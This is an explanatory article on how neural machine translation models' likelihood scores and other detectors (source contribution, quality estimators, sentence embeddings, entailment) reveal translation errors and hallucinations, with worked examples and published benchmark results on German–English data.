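# Using a translation model's likelihood to detect its own errors, from small mistranslations to severe hallucinations

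## What a translation model's likelihood measures, and the errors it might reveal

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to translate text from one language (the source) into another (the target). The network assigns a probability to every word it generates, and therefore to every sentence. A low probability can be a sign that the translation is wrong, and checking for it takes almost no extra computation because the network already calculates these probabilities.

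Warnings about errors matter because most readers of a translation cannot check it against the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, give the example of a sentence about the view from a window that is translated as praise for friendly staff. The English is fluent and contains no sign of the mistake. Whether the model's probability reveals a mistake depends a good deal on the kind of mistake. Most of the core experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used dedicated translation models of roughly 77 million to 600 million parameters, far smaller than the general-purpose language models that now also translate.

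### How a model writes a sentence

A translation model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Its encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers. Its decoder uses those numbers and the tokens written so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats until it picks a special end-of-sentence token.

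The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Neubig (2017) shows this in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* with "she went home", whose probability has four factors: the probability of "she", of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of stopping there. In a translation model, every factor also depends on the source.

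Picking the most probable token at each step can leave no good way to continue the sentence, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations, often five, and drops the least probable ones as it goes. The output is therefore a sentence to which the model assigns a high probability. On English–French text, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that only 20% of the tokens in beam-search output had a probability below 0.7, while human translations of the same sentences received much lower probabilities. A low probability is therefore informative, if at all, only when comparing outputs of the same model under the same search, because good translations can also have low probabilities.

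The probabilities themselves come from training on parallel text, that is, sentences paired with human translations. For each pair, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_{k} \log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

where *x* is the source, *y_k* is the *k*-th token of the human translation and *y_{<k}* stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token the human translator used next. During this process the preceding tokens are always the human's own, a practice called teacher forcing, so the model gets no experience of continuing from its own mistakes.

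The model is also not trained on translations marked as wrong. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, pointed out that the objective does not explicitly encourage any ranking among incorrect outputs, because these never appear in training. A wrong word gets a low probability only indirectly, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and training has shifted probability towards the words translators used in similar places.

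A translation's likelihood measures how well its exact wording fits what the model learned to expect, given the source. Being correct tends to raise it, but a correct translation can still have a low likelihood because the model also gives probability to other valid wordings. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from several models. The distinct translations together covered, on average, between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, even on text resembling the training data.

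### Sequence log-probability

Multiplying many numbers below 1 soon gives a vanishingly small one, so researchers add logarithms instead. The detector at the centre of this literature is the sequence log-probability, or Seq-Logprob, which Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, proposed as a test for hallucinations:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L}$$

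Here *L* is the number of tokens in the translation, and *p_1*, *p_2* and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each token in order, given the source and the tokens before it. The score is 0 if every token had probability 1, and it becomes more negative as confidence falls. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the negated score, which is high when confidence is low.

The sum is divided by *L* because every token adds a negative term, so an undivided sum would penalise longer translations. A correct translation of forty tokens, each at probability 0.78, sums to about −9.9. A ten-token hallucination with each token at 0.4 sums to −9.2, so it would score higher. Wu and colleagues noted the same problem in beam search, which favours short outputs without normalisation. They first divided by length, then by length raised to a power that usually worked best between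 0.6 and 0.7. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tests another remedy, a tuned reward for each word. The score a decoder prints may therefore differ from the plain average, and a threshold chosen for one will not suit the other.

An invented example shows how the average can miss a single wrong word but detect a hallucination. In a translation of twenty tokens, nineteen have probability 0.9 and one, a wrong word, has 0.05. The logarithms are −0.105 and −3.00, so the score is (19 × −0.105 − 3.00) / 20, or about −0.25. A correct but unusually phrased translation of the same length, with every token at 0.78, scores log 0.78, which is also about −0.25. No usable threshold on the average separates the two, even though the wrong word has a much lower probability than its neighbours. The ten-token hallucination with every token at 0.4 scores about −0.92, far below both.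 The wrong word contributes only a twentieth of its log-probability to the score, so it lowers the score much less than low confidence throughout the sentence does.

A severe error can still be harder to detect from likelihood if the model assigns high probability to most of the words in it. For example, the German–English model of Guerreiro and colleagues translated several unrelated source sentences as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They found that such outputs contain long stretches of text that recur in the training data, although few copy a training sentence exactly.

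Suppose such a stock sentence has ten tokens. The first has probability 0.02, because nothing in the source calls for it, and the other nine have 0.95 each, because the model has met the sequence many times. The score is −0.44, which is less than a third of the way from the correct sentence to the hallucination at −0.92. If the stock text runs on to twenty tokens, the score is −0.24 and the hallucination is level with the correct translation. (In a sentence that opens with "The", the improbable step may well come at the second token. The average is the same.)

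Experiments support this pattern. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text, gave it source sentences from other fields, and compared the probabilities of the correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens; after that, the two had similar probabilities. Ott and colleagues saw something similar when they scored copies of the source sentence, an error present in 1.1% to 2.0% of their training pairs. The first copied word was very improbable, but after three tokens the rest were almost certain.

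The model outputs such a sentence only if its opening survives the beam search. This is more likely when the beam is wide or the source doesn't strongly suggest an opening. Wang and Sennrich's model favoured the correct opening much more strongly on medical sources, so such sentences are less likely to arise this way on familiar text.

A correct translation can also score lower than a hallucination. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of human-annotated translations, includes the one-word input "Kemet.", which the model correctly rendered into Spanish as "Kemet." with a score of −2.76. In the same set, the model turned a fragment of a date and time into a Spanish sentence about a social security bill, and that translation scored higher, at −2.40. Dale, Voita and colleagues suggest that a short output made of a rare word is unlikely for the model. Dividing by length doesn't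 help in this case, since a very short output has few other tokens to average with.

### The kinds of error

The examples below run from mild to severe. The train sentence is invented. The omission comes from Dale and colleagues' *HalOmi*, and the three hallucinations come from Guerreiro and colleagues.

| Kind of error | What the source means | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | The train leaves on Tuesday. | The train leaves on Thursday. |
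| Omission | The discovery of a tomb in 1922 made its owner famous; many tombs had been robbed, but this one was almost untouched. | Only the part about the discovery and the fame |
| Oscillatory hallucination | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia. | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached hallucination | Bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. | A sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, near the station |
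| Fully detached hallucination | Move into the rooms, open the windows, enjoy the view. | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

A small error is a wrong word, name, number or grammatical form in a translation that otherwise follows its source. It can do as much damage as a hallucination, for example when a wrong day makes a traveller miss a train, but Guerreiro and colleagues classify it separately because it is still a mistaken rendering of a word in the source. A hallucination is a translation, or a substantial part of one, whose content is detached from the source. An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases. In a strongly detached hallucination, much of the content has no basis in the source, and in a fully detached one, none does.

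Some categories of error are harder to tell apart than others. Two professional translators who labelled the same sample agreed closely on fully detached hallucinations, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but reached only 0.45 on strongly detached ones and 0.42 on mistranslated names and dates. For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues had annotators ask three questions in doubtful cases: whether the suspicious word shares a general category of meaning with some source word, whether it has a semantic connection with one, and whether any reasonable theory could explain how the model got from one to the other. If all three answers were no, the word counted as a hallucination. The annotators then graded severity by counting invented words, and one or two were enough for a mild hallucination. Figures from the two projects are therefore not directly comparable.

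An omission, or undergeneration, is source content missing from the translation. Omissions are hard to detect with any score built on output probabilities, because the missing words have no tokens and so no probabilities to average. The only sign may be a somewhat improbable token where the model skipped ahead or stopped early.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on error detection use "out of distribution" in two senses. It can describe a source text that is unlike the model's training data, such as Reddit comments given to a model trained on news. It can also describe an output that does not resemble a good translation, whatever the source.

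Unfamiliar source text and translation errors often occur together. Human judges of Wang and Sennrich's medical model found hallucinations in 33% to 35% of its translations of text from unfamiliar fields, against 1% to 2% for medical text. But either can occur alone. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured how far test sentences lay from the training data of an English–French model. This distance distinguished a set of 2014 news articles from held-out training text fairly well, yet the model translated the articles better, scoring 0.731 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic quality metric that runs from 0 to 1. Conversely, the hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues collected arose on cleaned sentences from the same collection as the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar sources would probably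 have missed them.

A wrong translation may also read as ordinary English, such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A detector that examined only the output would miss the error, so catching it requires some measure of how the output relates to its source.

### What each detector compares a translation with

Several detectors depend on training data, but in different ways. Sequence log-probability uses the data only through the trained model's weights, so the data can be discarded after training.

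Ren and colleagues measured how far a sentence is from the training examples. They averaged the network's internal vectors over each sentence, fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the averages for 100,000 training sentences, and calculated a new sentence's distance from the centre, allowing for the distribution's spread. This requires the training set, or at least a summary of it.

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) compare a translation with the model's own good translations. They ran the model on held-out text, kept the 250,000 translations that an automatic metric rated best, and recorded the attention pattern for each, meaning how heavily the decoder drew on each source token. A new translation is suspect if its attention pattern is far from even the closest recorded patterns.

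Detectors also differ in where their information comes from. An internal detector uses only quantities from the model that produced the translation, and sequence log-probability is the simplest example. An external detector uses a second model. *HalOmi* calls attention distance a "gray-area" method because it uses the translation model's internals but also needs a large outside collection of good translations.

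One common external detector is a quality estimator, a network that reads the source and its translation and predicts how a human judge would rate the translation, without seeing a human translation. CometKiwi, which won a 2022 competition for such systems, has more than 565 million parameters and was trained on over a million human judgements. Another is a sentence-embedding model such as LaBSE, which turns sentences from many languages into vectors so that a sentence and its translation are close together. The similarity between the two vectors then serves as the detector. Metrics that compare the output with a human translation are useful in research, but a live system has no human translation to compare against.

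### Thresholds and measures

A detector gives each translation a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an error. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues set the threshold to flag roughly the worst-scoring 0.4% of translations on clean, familiar text, and found that a sample of 10,000 was enough to set it. When a missed error could do serious harm, users should choose a threshold that flags more translations.

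Recall is the share of bad translations that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are bad. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable translations that the detector flags. In the invented example, a threshold of −0.4 catches the hallucination at −0.92 and the ten-token stock sentence but misses the wrong word. A threshold high enough to catch the wrong word also flags correct sentences with unusual phrasing.

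AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random bad translation as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use, papers usually add a figure at a fixed operating point. Dale and colleagues (2022) reported precision at 90% recall, while Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues reported the false positive rate at 90% recall.

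When errors are rarer, a detector's precision falls even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If 1,000 of 10,000 translations are bad, it flags 900 bad ones and 900 good ones, so its precision is 50%. If only 100 are bad, it flags 90 bad ones and 990 good ones, and its precision drops to about 8%.

Researchers have to work with test sets rich in errors, because a random sample would contain hardly any hallucinations. In the annotated German–English data, about 9% of the translations are hallucinations, compared with the 0.2% to 2% that earlier studies reported for familiar text. Precision on such a set does not carry over to a live system, where errors are scarcer, which tends to lower precision. The false positive rate may not carry over either, but it is probably lower in a live system, because many of the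 correct translations in the test set were included after some detector had scored them badly.

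## Ten detectors compared on 3,415 German–English translations

Before 2022, most researchers who studied hallucinated translations provoked them by corrupting the source sentence, adding noise to the training data or testing a model on unfamiliar text. They then counted the hallucinations with automatic detectors they had not checked against human judgement. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues applied ten detectors to a model's ordinary output on clean, familiar text and had professional translators label a selection of the translations. Later researchers used the same labelled set to test newer detectors, including one that measures how much the source contributed to a translation and one that compares a translation's attention patterns with those of good translations.

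### The model and the labelled set

The model was a Transformer, the standard type of neural network for translation, with about 77 million parameters. The researchers trained it on a random two-thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs released for a 2018 translation competition and kept the rest for testing. Some of the held-out pairs were noisy, so the researchers scored them with a cleaning tool and discarded those with low scores. The model then translated the German side of the remaining 1.3 million or so pairs.

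Because hallucinations are rare in such output, the researchers used the detectors to choose which translations to label. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). Two of the ten detectors give only a yes or a no, and they flagged far fewer translations. The merged set has 3,415 translations.

Two translators, hired after a test and trained in three one-hour sessions, decided whether each translation was correct and labelled the type of any serious error. They judged 2,048 correct, or 60%. Another 1,073 had lesser errors, such as omissions and wrong names, and 294 were hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors in the same data, so the two papers classify 29 translations differently.

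Both translators labelled a shared sample of 400 translations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on oscillatory hallucinations, slightly higher on fully detached ones, 0.73 on omissions and 0.62 on whether a translation was correct. Results for strongly detached hallucinations and for wrong names and dates are the least certain, because the translators agreed much less on those, and a detector can hardly match labels on which two professionals often disagree.

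The 118 translations in the fully detached group contain only 44 different outputs, four of which are exact copies of sentences in the training data.

### The ten detectors

Two detectors, chrF2 and COMET, compare the output with a human translation. The researchers included them to estimate the best performance the other detectors could reach. The chrF2 metric counts the short character sequences that the two translations share. COMET is a neural network that predicts a human quality rating from the source, the output and the human translation. A third detector, COMET-QE, is the quality-estimation version of COMET and doesn't use the human translation.

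Two simple rules detect symptoms of hallucination in the text. The repeated-phrase rule counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence in the output occurs, does the same for the source, and flags the translation if the output's count is higher by at least two. The repeated-output rule flags a translation that the model produced for several different sources. Both rules flag a translation only if it is also among the 1% with the lowest quality scores.

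Attention supplies two more detectors. Earlier researchers believed that a model ignoring its source would put most of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence token, which carries no content. One detector measures the share of attention that goes to this token. The other, called Attn-ign-SRC in the papers and the ignored-source score here, is the proportion of source words that receive less than 0.2 units of attention over the whole translation. (Each output token distributes one unit.)

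Besides sequence log-probability, the researchers tested a second measure of the model's own uncertainty, dropout disagreement. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, here with a probability of 30%, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Systems normally turn dropout off when they translate. If it stays on, every run uses a slightly different network and may give a different translation. The researchers generated ten such translations per source and measured how closely each matched the original output in wording. They treated low average similarity as a sign that the original output might be wrong.

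The tenth detector is a trained token classifier. Its developers made training data by corrupting random words in translations and having a language model fill in replacements, then trained a second language model to spot the replacements. The detection score is the share of words in a translation that this classifier marks as hallucinated.

### Which errors each detector caught

For each kind of error, the researchers counted how many labelled examples were among the 0.4% of translations that each detector scored worst. Sequence log-probability found more hallucinations than any other detector that works without a human translation, and about as many as COMET. The ignored-source score came next, but sequence log-probability also flagged nearly all the hallucinations that score found. Dropout disagreement also did fairly well, so for most hallucinations, a small random change to the network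 produces a different sentence.

Several methods designed for hallucinations did badly. Almost all the translations flagged for attention to the end-of-sentence token were correct, as were most of those flagged by the token classifier. The repeated-phrase rule flagged 32 translations, all of them oscillatory hallucinations, but missed the other 54. The repeated-output rule flagged 47, of which 18 were correct, 19 had lesser errors and only 7 were fully detached. Most fully detached outputs did recur, so it is surprising that the rule caught so few. The rule also required a quality score in the bottom 1%, which probably excluded the other recurring ones.

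Results differed a good deal by kind of error:

| Kind of error | Detectors that did well | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached hallucination | Sequence log-probability, ignored-source score, COMET, chrF2 | COMET-QE missed almost all |
| Strongly detached hallucination | Sequence log-probability, ahead of COMET | COMET-QE |
| Oscillatory hallucination | COMET and COMET-QE | The repeated-phrase rule missed more than half |
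| Omission | Ignored-source score, by a wide margin | |
| Wrong name or date | Token classifier, the best of the detectors other than quality metrics | |
| Lesser errors taken together | COMET and COMET-QE | |

The ignored-source score suits omissions because words that the model skips receive little attention. Typically, attention moves through the source in order, as in a good translation, but stops early. The token classifier's success with names fits its training, since a wrong name in an otherwise sound sentence looks much like the replaced words it was trained to detect. Its training data included few if any examples of whole sentences unconnected to the source.

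Hallucinations usually fell in the tails of several detectors, while most lesser errors and most correct translations fell in the tail of only one. A translation that several detectors flag is therefore more likely to be a hallucination than one that a single detector flags.

Later papers scored some of these detectors, and newer ones, by AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The table below gives their results on the German–English set. The rows for sequence log-probability, the ignored-source score and CometKiwi come from Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, and those for COMET and COMET-QE come from Dale and colleagues. The last row comes from *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced a family of quality metrics that also mark the wrong words. The papers count hallucinations slightly differently, so differences of a few hundredths between rows from different papers mean little.

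| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Ignored-source score | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 |
| COMET (uses a human translation) | 0.834 | 0.877 | – | – |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.661 | – | – |
| CometKiwi | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| xCOMET-XXL, source only | 0.902 | 0.959 | – | 0.866 |

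Sequence log-probability detects fully detached hallucinations as well as xCOMET-XXL, a separate model with more than 7 billion parameters. It is much worse at detecting oscillatory hallucinations, which repeat a phrase. It wrongly flags 5% of the other translations when set to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations, and 73% when set to catch 90% of the oscillatory ones. This is probably because a repeated phrase is easy to predict from its first occurrence, so the repetition raises the average log-probability.

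A Nepali–English test by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues gave a more extreme result. They had no hallucination labels for this language pair, so they counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three human raters had given it the minimum score of 1 out of 100. Only 30 translations qualified, and almost all were repetitions. Sequence log-probability had an AUROC of 0.264, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model was usually more confident in these translations than in the others. On Romanian–English, where almost all of the 237 hallucinations were fully detached, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.920.

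How far sequence log-probability outperforms COMET-QE also depends on the threshold. With the cut-off at the worst 0.4% of scores, it finds more than twice as many hallucinations as COMET-QE. At 90% recall the difference disappears: sequence log-probability wrongly flags 59% of the translations that are not hallucinations, and COMET-QE 57%. Both detectors need a very loose threshold to catch the last few hallucinations, which for sequence log-probability are mostly repetitions and partly detached sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend sequence log-probability for "preventive settings", where missing a hallucination would be harmful. Their evidence supports this for a strict threshold, but it does not show that likelihood alone can catch nearly all hallucinations without too many false alarms.

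### Why COMET-QE missed the worst translations

COMET-QE was among the best quality estimators of its time, and its failure on output completely unrelated to the source surprised the researchers. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but very few were hallucinations. Dale and colleagues found that its scores for hallucinations and lesser errors overlapped heavily. Lesser errors are more than three times as common in the set, so they make up most of the translations it ranks lowest.

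The usual explanation is that quality estimators learn mostly from ratings of reasonable translations, so their training data contains few fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Results from newer estimators fit this explanation. CometKiwi, whose training ratings cover many very poor translations and some hallucinations, reached an AUROC of 0.870 on this set, compared with 0.702 for COMET-QE. The largest version of *xCOMET*, whose final training stage included synthetic hallucinations, reached 0.902. Size alone does not seem to account for the improvement, because the *xCOMET* paper reports only 0.839 for a much larger version of CometKiwi. The newer estimators also differ from COMET-QE in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

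xCOMET-XXL did slightly better without the human translation (0.902) than with it (0.890). Its developers suspect that the metric relies too much on the human translation. A strongly detached or repetitive output can share words with the human translation, which raises the output's score.

COMET-QE's weakness also affects any system that uses it as a second check. To avoid false alarms, earlier researchers kept a flag only if a quality metric also rated the translation badly. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this filter with COMET-QE, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability had found. Earlier work on unfamiliar text treated every translation with a chrF2 score below 1% as a hallucination. This cut-off failed on Guerreiro and colleagues' clean data, where it flagged only two of the 1.3 million translations.

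### How the selection of examples affects the results

Even the 2,048 correct translations are in the labelled set because some detector scored them badly. The set therefore tests each detector on unusually difficult examples, many of which are its own false alarms.

The size of the effect can be estimated for sequence log-probability. In ordinary use, 0.4% of this model's translations score below the detector's threshold. In the labelled set at least 14% do, because the researchers deliberately took nearly 500 translations from that range. A hallucination scoring exactly at the threshold therefore ranks as worse than 99.6% of ordinary translations, but at most 86% of the labelled ones.

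The same distortion affects the false alarm rate. About a third of the labelled translations that sequence log-probability flags are correct. That is roughly 160 of the set's 2,048 correct translations, or 8%, whereas in everyday use the share of correct translations flagged must be below 0.4%. The AUROC of 0.834 and the 59% false positive rate at 90% recall therefore understate how well the detector separates the hallucinations in this set from everyday translations.

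Recall has the opposite problem, because a hallucination could not be selected if none of the ten detectors placed it in its worst 0.4%. Nobody knows how many such hallucinations the 1.3 million translations contain. The two detectors that had human translations reduce this gap, since they could find hallucinations that the model produced with confidence. Even so, "90% recall" means 90% of the hallucinations that at least one of the ten detectors could find.

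Comparisons with newer detectors are also slightly unfair to the original ten. The set contains hundreds of translations chosen because sequence log-probability scored them badly, including its false alarms, but none chosen because CometKiwi or xCOMET scored them badly. This may explain some of the improvement in the table. The Romanian–English data gives some independent support for the newer estimators, but CometKiwi was trained on those translations, so its near-perfect score there (0.996) is not a fair test.

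The set also covers only one small model and one language pair with abundant training data. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents about a hundred times as many translations, 350,959 in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages.

### Replacing the flagged translations

Because dropout changes most hallucinations, Guerreiro and colleagues asked whether some of the alternative translations were good. They randomly sampled 200 labelled translations that sequence log-probability had flagged. For each source, they generated ten alternatives with dropout on, scored them with COMET-QE and kept the best. The translators then labelled these replacements.

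The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so false alarms did little harm. Generating ten more translations for 0.4% of sentences adds only about 4% to the total number of translations. The researchers concluded that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" in generation, since the same network with small random changes can usually translate the sentence. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, which is consistent with their connection to text that appeared often in the training data.

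COMET-QE worked well for choosing the best of ten candidate translations, although it failed as a detector. This task mostly requires identifying a good translation, which its training prepared it for. Choosing by sequence log-probability gave slightly worse results.

Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment on a harder sample, in which 55% of the original translations were hallucinations and only 20% were correct. When COMET-QE chose among alternative translations, the correct share rose to 54%. The proportion of faulty translations fell by a little over two-fifths, compared with more than three-quarters in the first experiment. Different annotators and instructions may explain part of the gap, but the gain clearly depends on which translations the detector flags. Dropout gave better results than the other ways of producing alternatives they tested, such as a wider beam search and random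 sampling. Quality continued to rise beyond ten candidates.

Another option is to train the model to hallucinate less. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for a language model with 7 billion parameters and reports an average reduction in hallucinations of 96%. The detector used to measure that reduction had also helped to build the training data, so the researchers checked the result with the repeated-phrase rule. By that measure, hallucinations fell from 0.81% to 0.06% of translations on average across five languages. The rule is a useful independent check because it had perfect precision on the German–English set, but it detects only repetition, so the second result does not show whether fluent, detached output became less common.

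### Lesser errors among the lowest-probability translations

The repair experiment also shows that an extremely low sequence log-probability is a warning of lesser errors as well as hallucinations. Of the 200 flagged translations, 67% were wrong before the repair. Afterwards, 15% were still wrong, and hallucinations had fallen about threefold. Even if all the remaining errors were hallucinations, hallucinations made up at most about 45% of the original sample, so at least 22% had lesser errors.

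These percentages describe only the flagged translations in the labelled set, which do not represent the worst 0.4% as a whole. The researchers took all of the bottom 250 but only a sample of the others, so the very lowest scores are over-represented. The flagged translations also include some that were chosen because other detectors scored them badly. Among all 5,000 or so translations below the threshold, the correct share is probably higher than 33%.

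The experiment also cannot show how many lesser errors the detector misses, because that depends on how many of the 99.6% of translations above the threshold have them. Suppose that 22% of the 5,000 flagged translations, or 1,100, have lesser errors. If 0.5% of all 1.3 million translations have them, there are 6,500 and the detector finds 17%. If 5% do, there are 65,000 and the detector finds less than 2%, yet the 33% figure is equally compatible with either rate.

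Other evidence suggests that sequence log-probability misses many errors. In Dale and colleagues' plot of its scores on the labelled set, lesser errors were distributed much like correct translations. Strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one near the fully detached hallucinations and one near the lesser errors.

The labels also leave out many small errors. One of the repaired translations that Guerreiro and colleagues present as correct describes phones that can do everything except "laundry and dustproofing", where the German means vacuuming. Another has the film director Murnau returning to "theater tests" instead of rehearsals. Both are small errors by the definition used here, but the annotators accepted them because the sentences otherwise follow their sources. To test whether likelihood reveals such mistakes, a study needs translations chosen without detectors, with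 every wrong word marked.

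## Measuring how much the source contributed to a translation

A token's probability depends on both the source and the tokens already written, but a high probability does not show which of them produced it. Suppose a model translating from German has written "The staff were very friendly and". It could give "helpful" a probability of 0.95 because the source contains *hilfsbereit*, in which case the word is a translation, or merely because "helpful" completes a familiar English phrase, in which case it is a hallucination.

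One way to tell these cases apart is to measure what share of the influence on each token came from the source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) did this with layerwise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's score for the predicted token back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. The total stays constant, so the shares of the source tokens and of the tokens already written add up to 1.

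In the researchers' English–French models, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. When the researchers replaced the words already written with the opening of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped at every later position, even when that opening was a single token. This is consistent with a stock sentence becoming almost certain after its first few words. But because the researchers supplied the unrelated opening, the experiment could not show whether the share also falls when a model hallucinates on its own.

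### Computing the source's share

The method that later served as a detector is ALTI+, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. It needs less computation than relevance propagation. It relies on the fact that each attention step in a Transformer computes a new vector for every token position by adding up transformed versions of its input vectors. The output *y* at one position is therefore a sum of vectors *v_1*, *v_2* and so on, one for each input token, plus a constant. ALTI+ gives input *j* the contribution

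$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\| - \|y - v_j\|)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\| - \|y - v_k\|)}$$

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An input whose vector lies close to the output gets a large contribution, and one whose vector lies far away gets zero. If *y* is (4, 2) and two inputs supply (3, 1) and (1, 1), their distances from *y* are 2 and 4. Subtracting these from 6, the size of *y*, gives 4 and 2, so the contributions are two-thirds and one-third.

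Each decoder layer combines vectors from the source with a vector that carries information from the target tokens already generated. ALTI+ divides that vector's contribution among those tokens, then traces all the contributions back through the layers. Suppose the source contributes 0.6 of every vector in the lower layer of a two-layer decoder. If 0.3 of an upper-layer vector comes directly from the source and 0.7 from lower-layer vectors, the source's total share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the earlier target tokens account for the other 0.28.

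To turn this into a detector, Dale and colleagues added up the shares of all source tokens for each target token and averaged the result over the translation:

$$\text{source contribution} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i} r_{k,i}$$

Here *r_{k,i}* is the share that source token *i* contributed to target token *k*, and *L* is the number of tokens in the translation. A low value suggests a hallucination. Like sequence log-probability, this is an internal detector.

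ALTI+ leaves out some parts of the network, including the final step that turns the last vector into probabilities. It therefore estimates how much of the information in that vector came from the source, but doesn't explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

Its contributions are still more informative than raw attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues compared both with human word alignments and measured an error rate of 38.8% for the contributions and 47.7% for the weights. Much of the raw attention went to the source's end-of-sentence token, which contributed almost nothing to the output. The model attended to this token more when it relied on the words it had already written, which it also does in good translations, for example to finish a word it has begun. This may be why attention to the end-of-sentence token failed as a detector on the German–English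 data.

The source's share dropped when the researchers provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown token among the words already written. In a multilingual model, the share was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. A threshold that suits one language pair may therefore flag far too many translations in another.

### Comparing meanings with a second model

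Dale and colleagues also tested external detectors that compare the source and the translation directly. One is LaBSE similarity, the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors. LaBSE was trained to rank the true translation of a sentence above other candidates by a margin. LASER, an older alternative, also produces sentence vectors that can be compared across languages, but it was not trained on this ranking task.

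Another external detector uses entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The researchers took a language model trained to recognise entailment in 15 languages and multiplied the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source. The product is high only if both probabilities are high. If a translation omits half of its source, the source still entails the translation, but the translation no longer entails the source, so the product falls. Two-way entailment can therefore detect omissions as well as invented content. Testing only whether the source entails the translation would miss omissions. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines hallucination by this one-way test, so its definition misses them too.

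### Results on the German–English translations

The table shows how these detectors performed on the 3,415 labelled translations, which over-represent false alarms from sequence log-probability. Precision is measured at 90% recall.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
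| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| Two-way entailment | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

Source contribution detects fully detached hallucinations much better than likelihood does. At 90% recall, sequence log-probability raises about two false alarms for every hallucination it finds, while source contribution raises about one false alarm for every two hallucinations. Source contribution is nearly as good as LaBSE and doesn't require a second model.

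Source contribution is hardly better than likelihood at detecting hallucinations of all kinds, including partial and repetitive ones. Flagging translations at random would give a precision of about 9.5%, the share of hallucinations in the set. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, source contribution has to flag about two-thirds of all the translations, and even LaBSE, the best detector in the table, has to flag about one-third.

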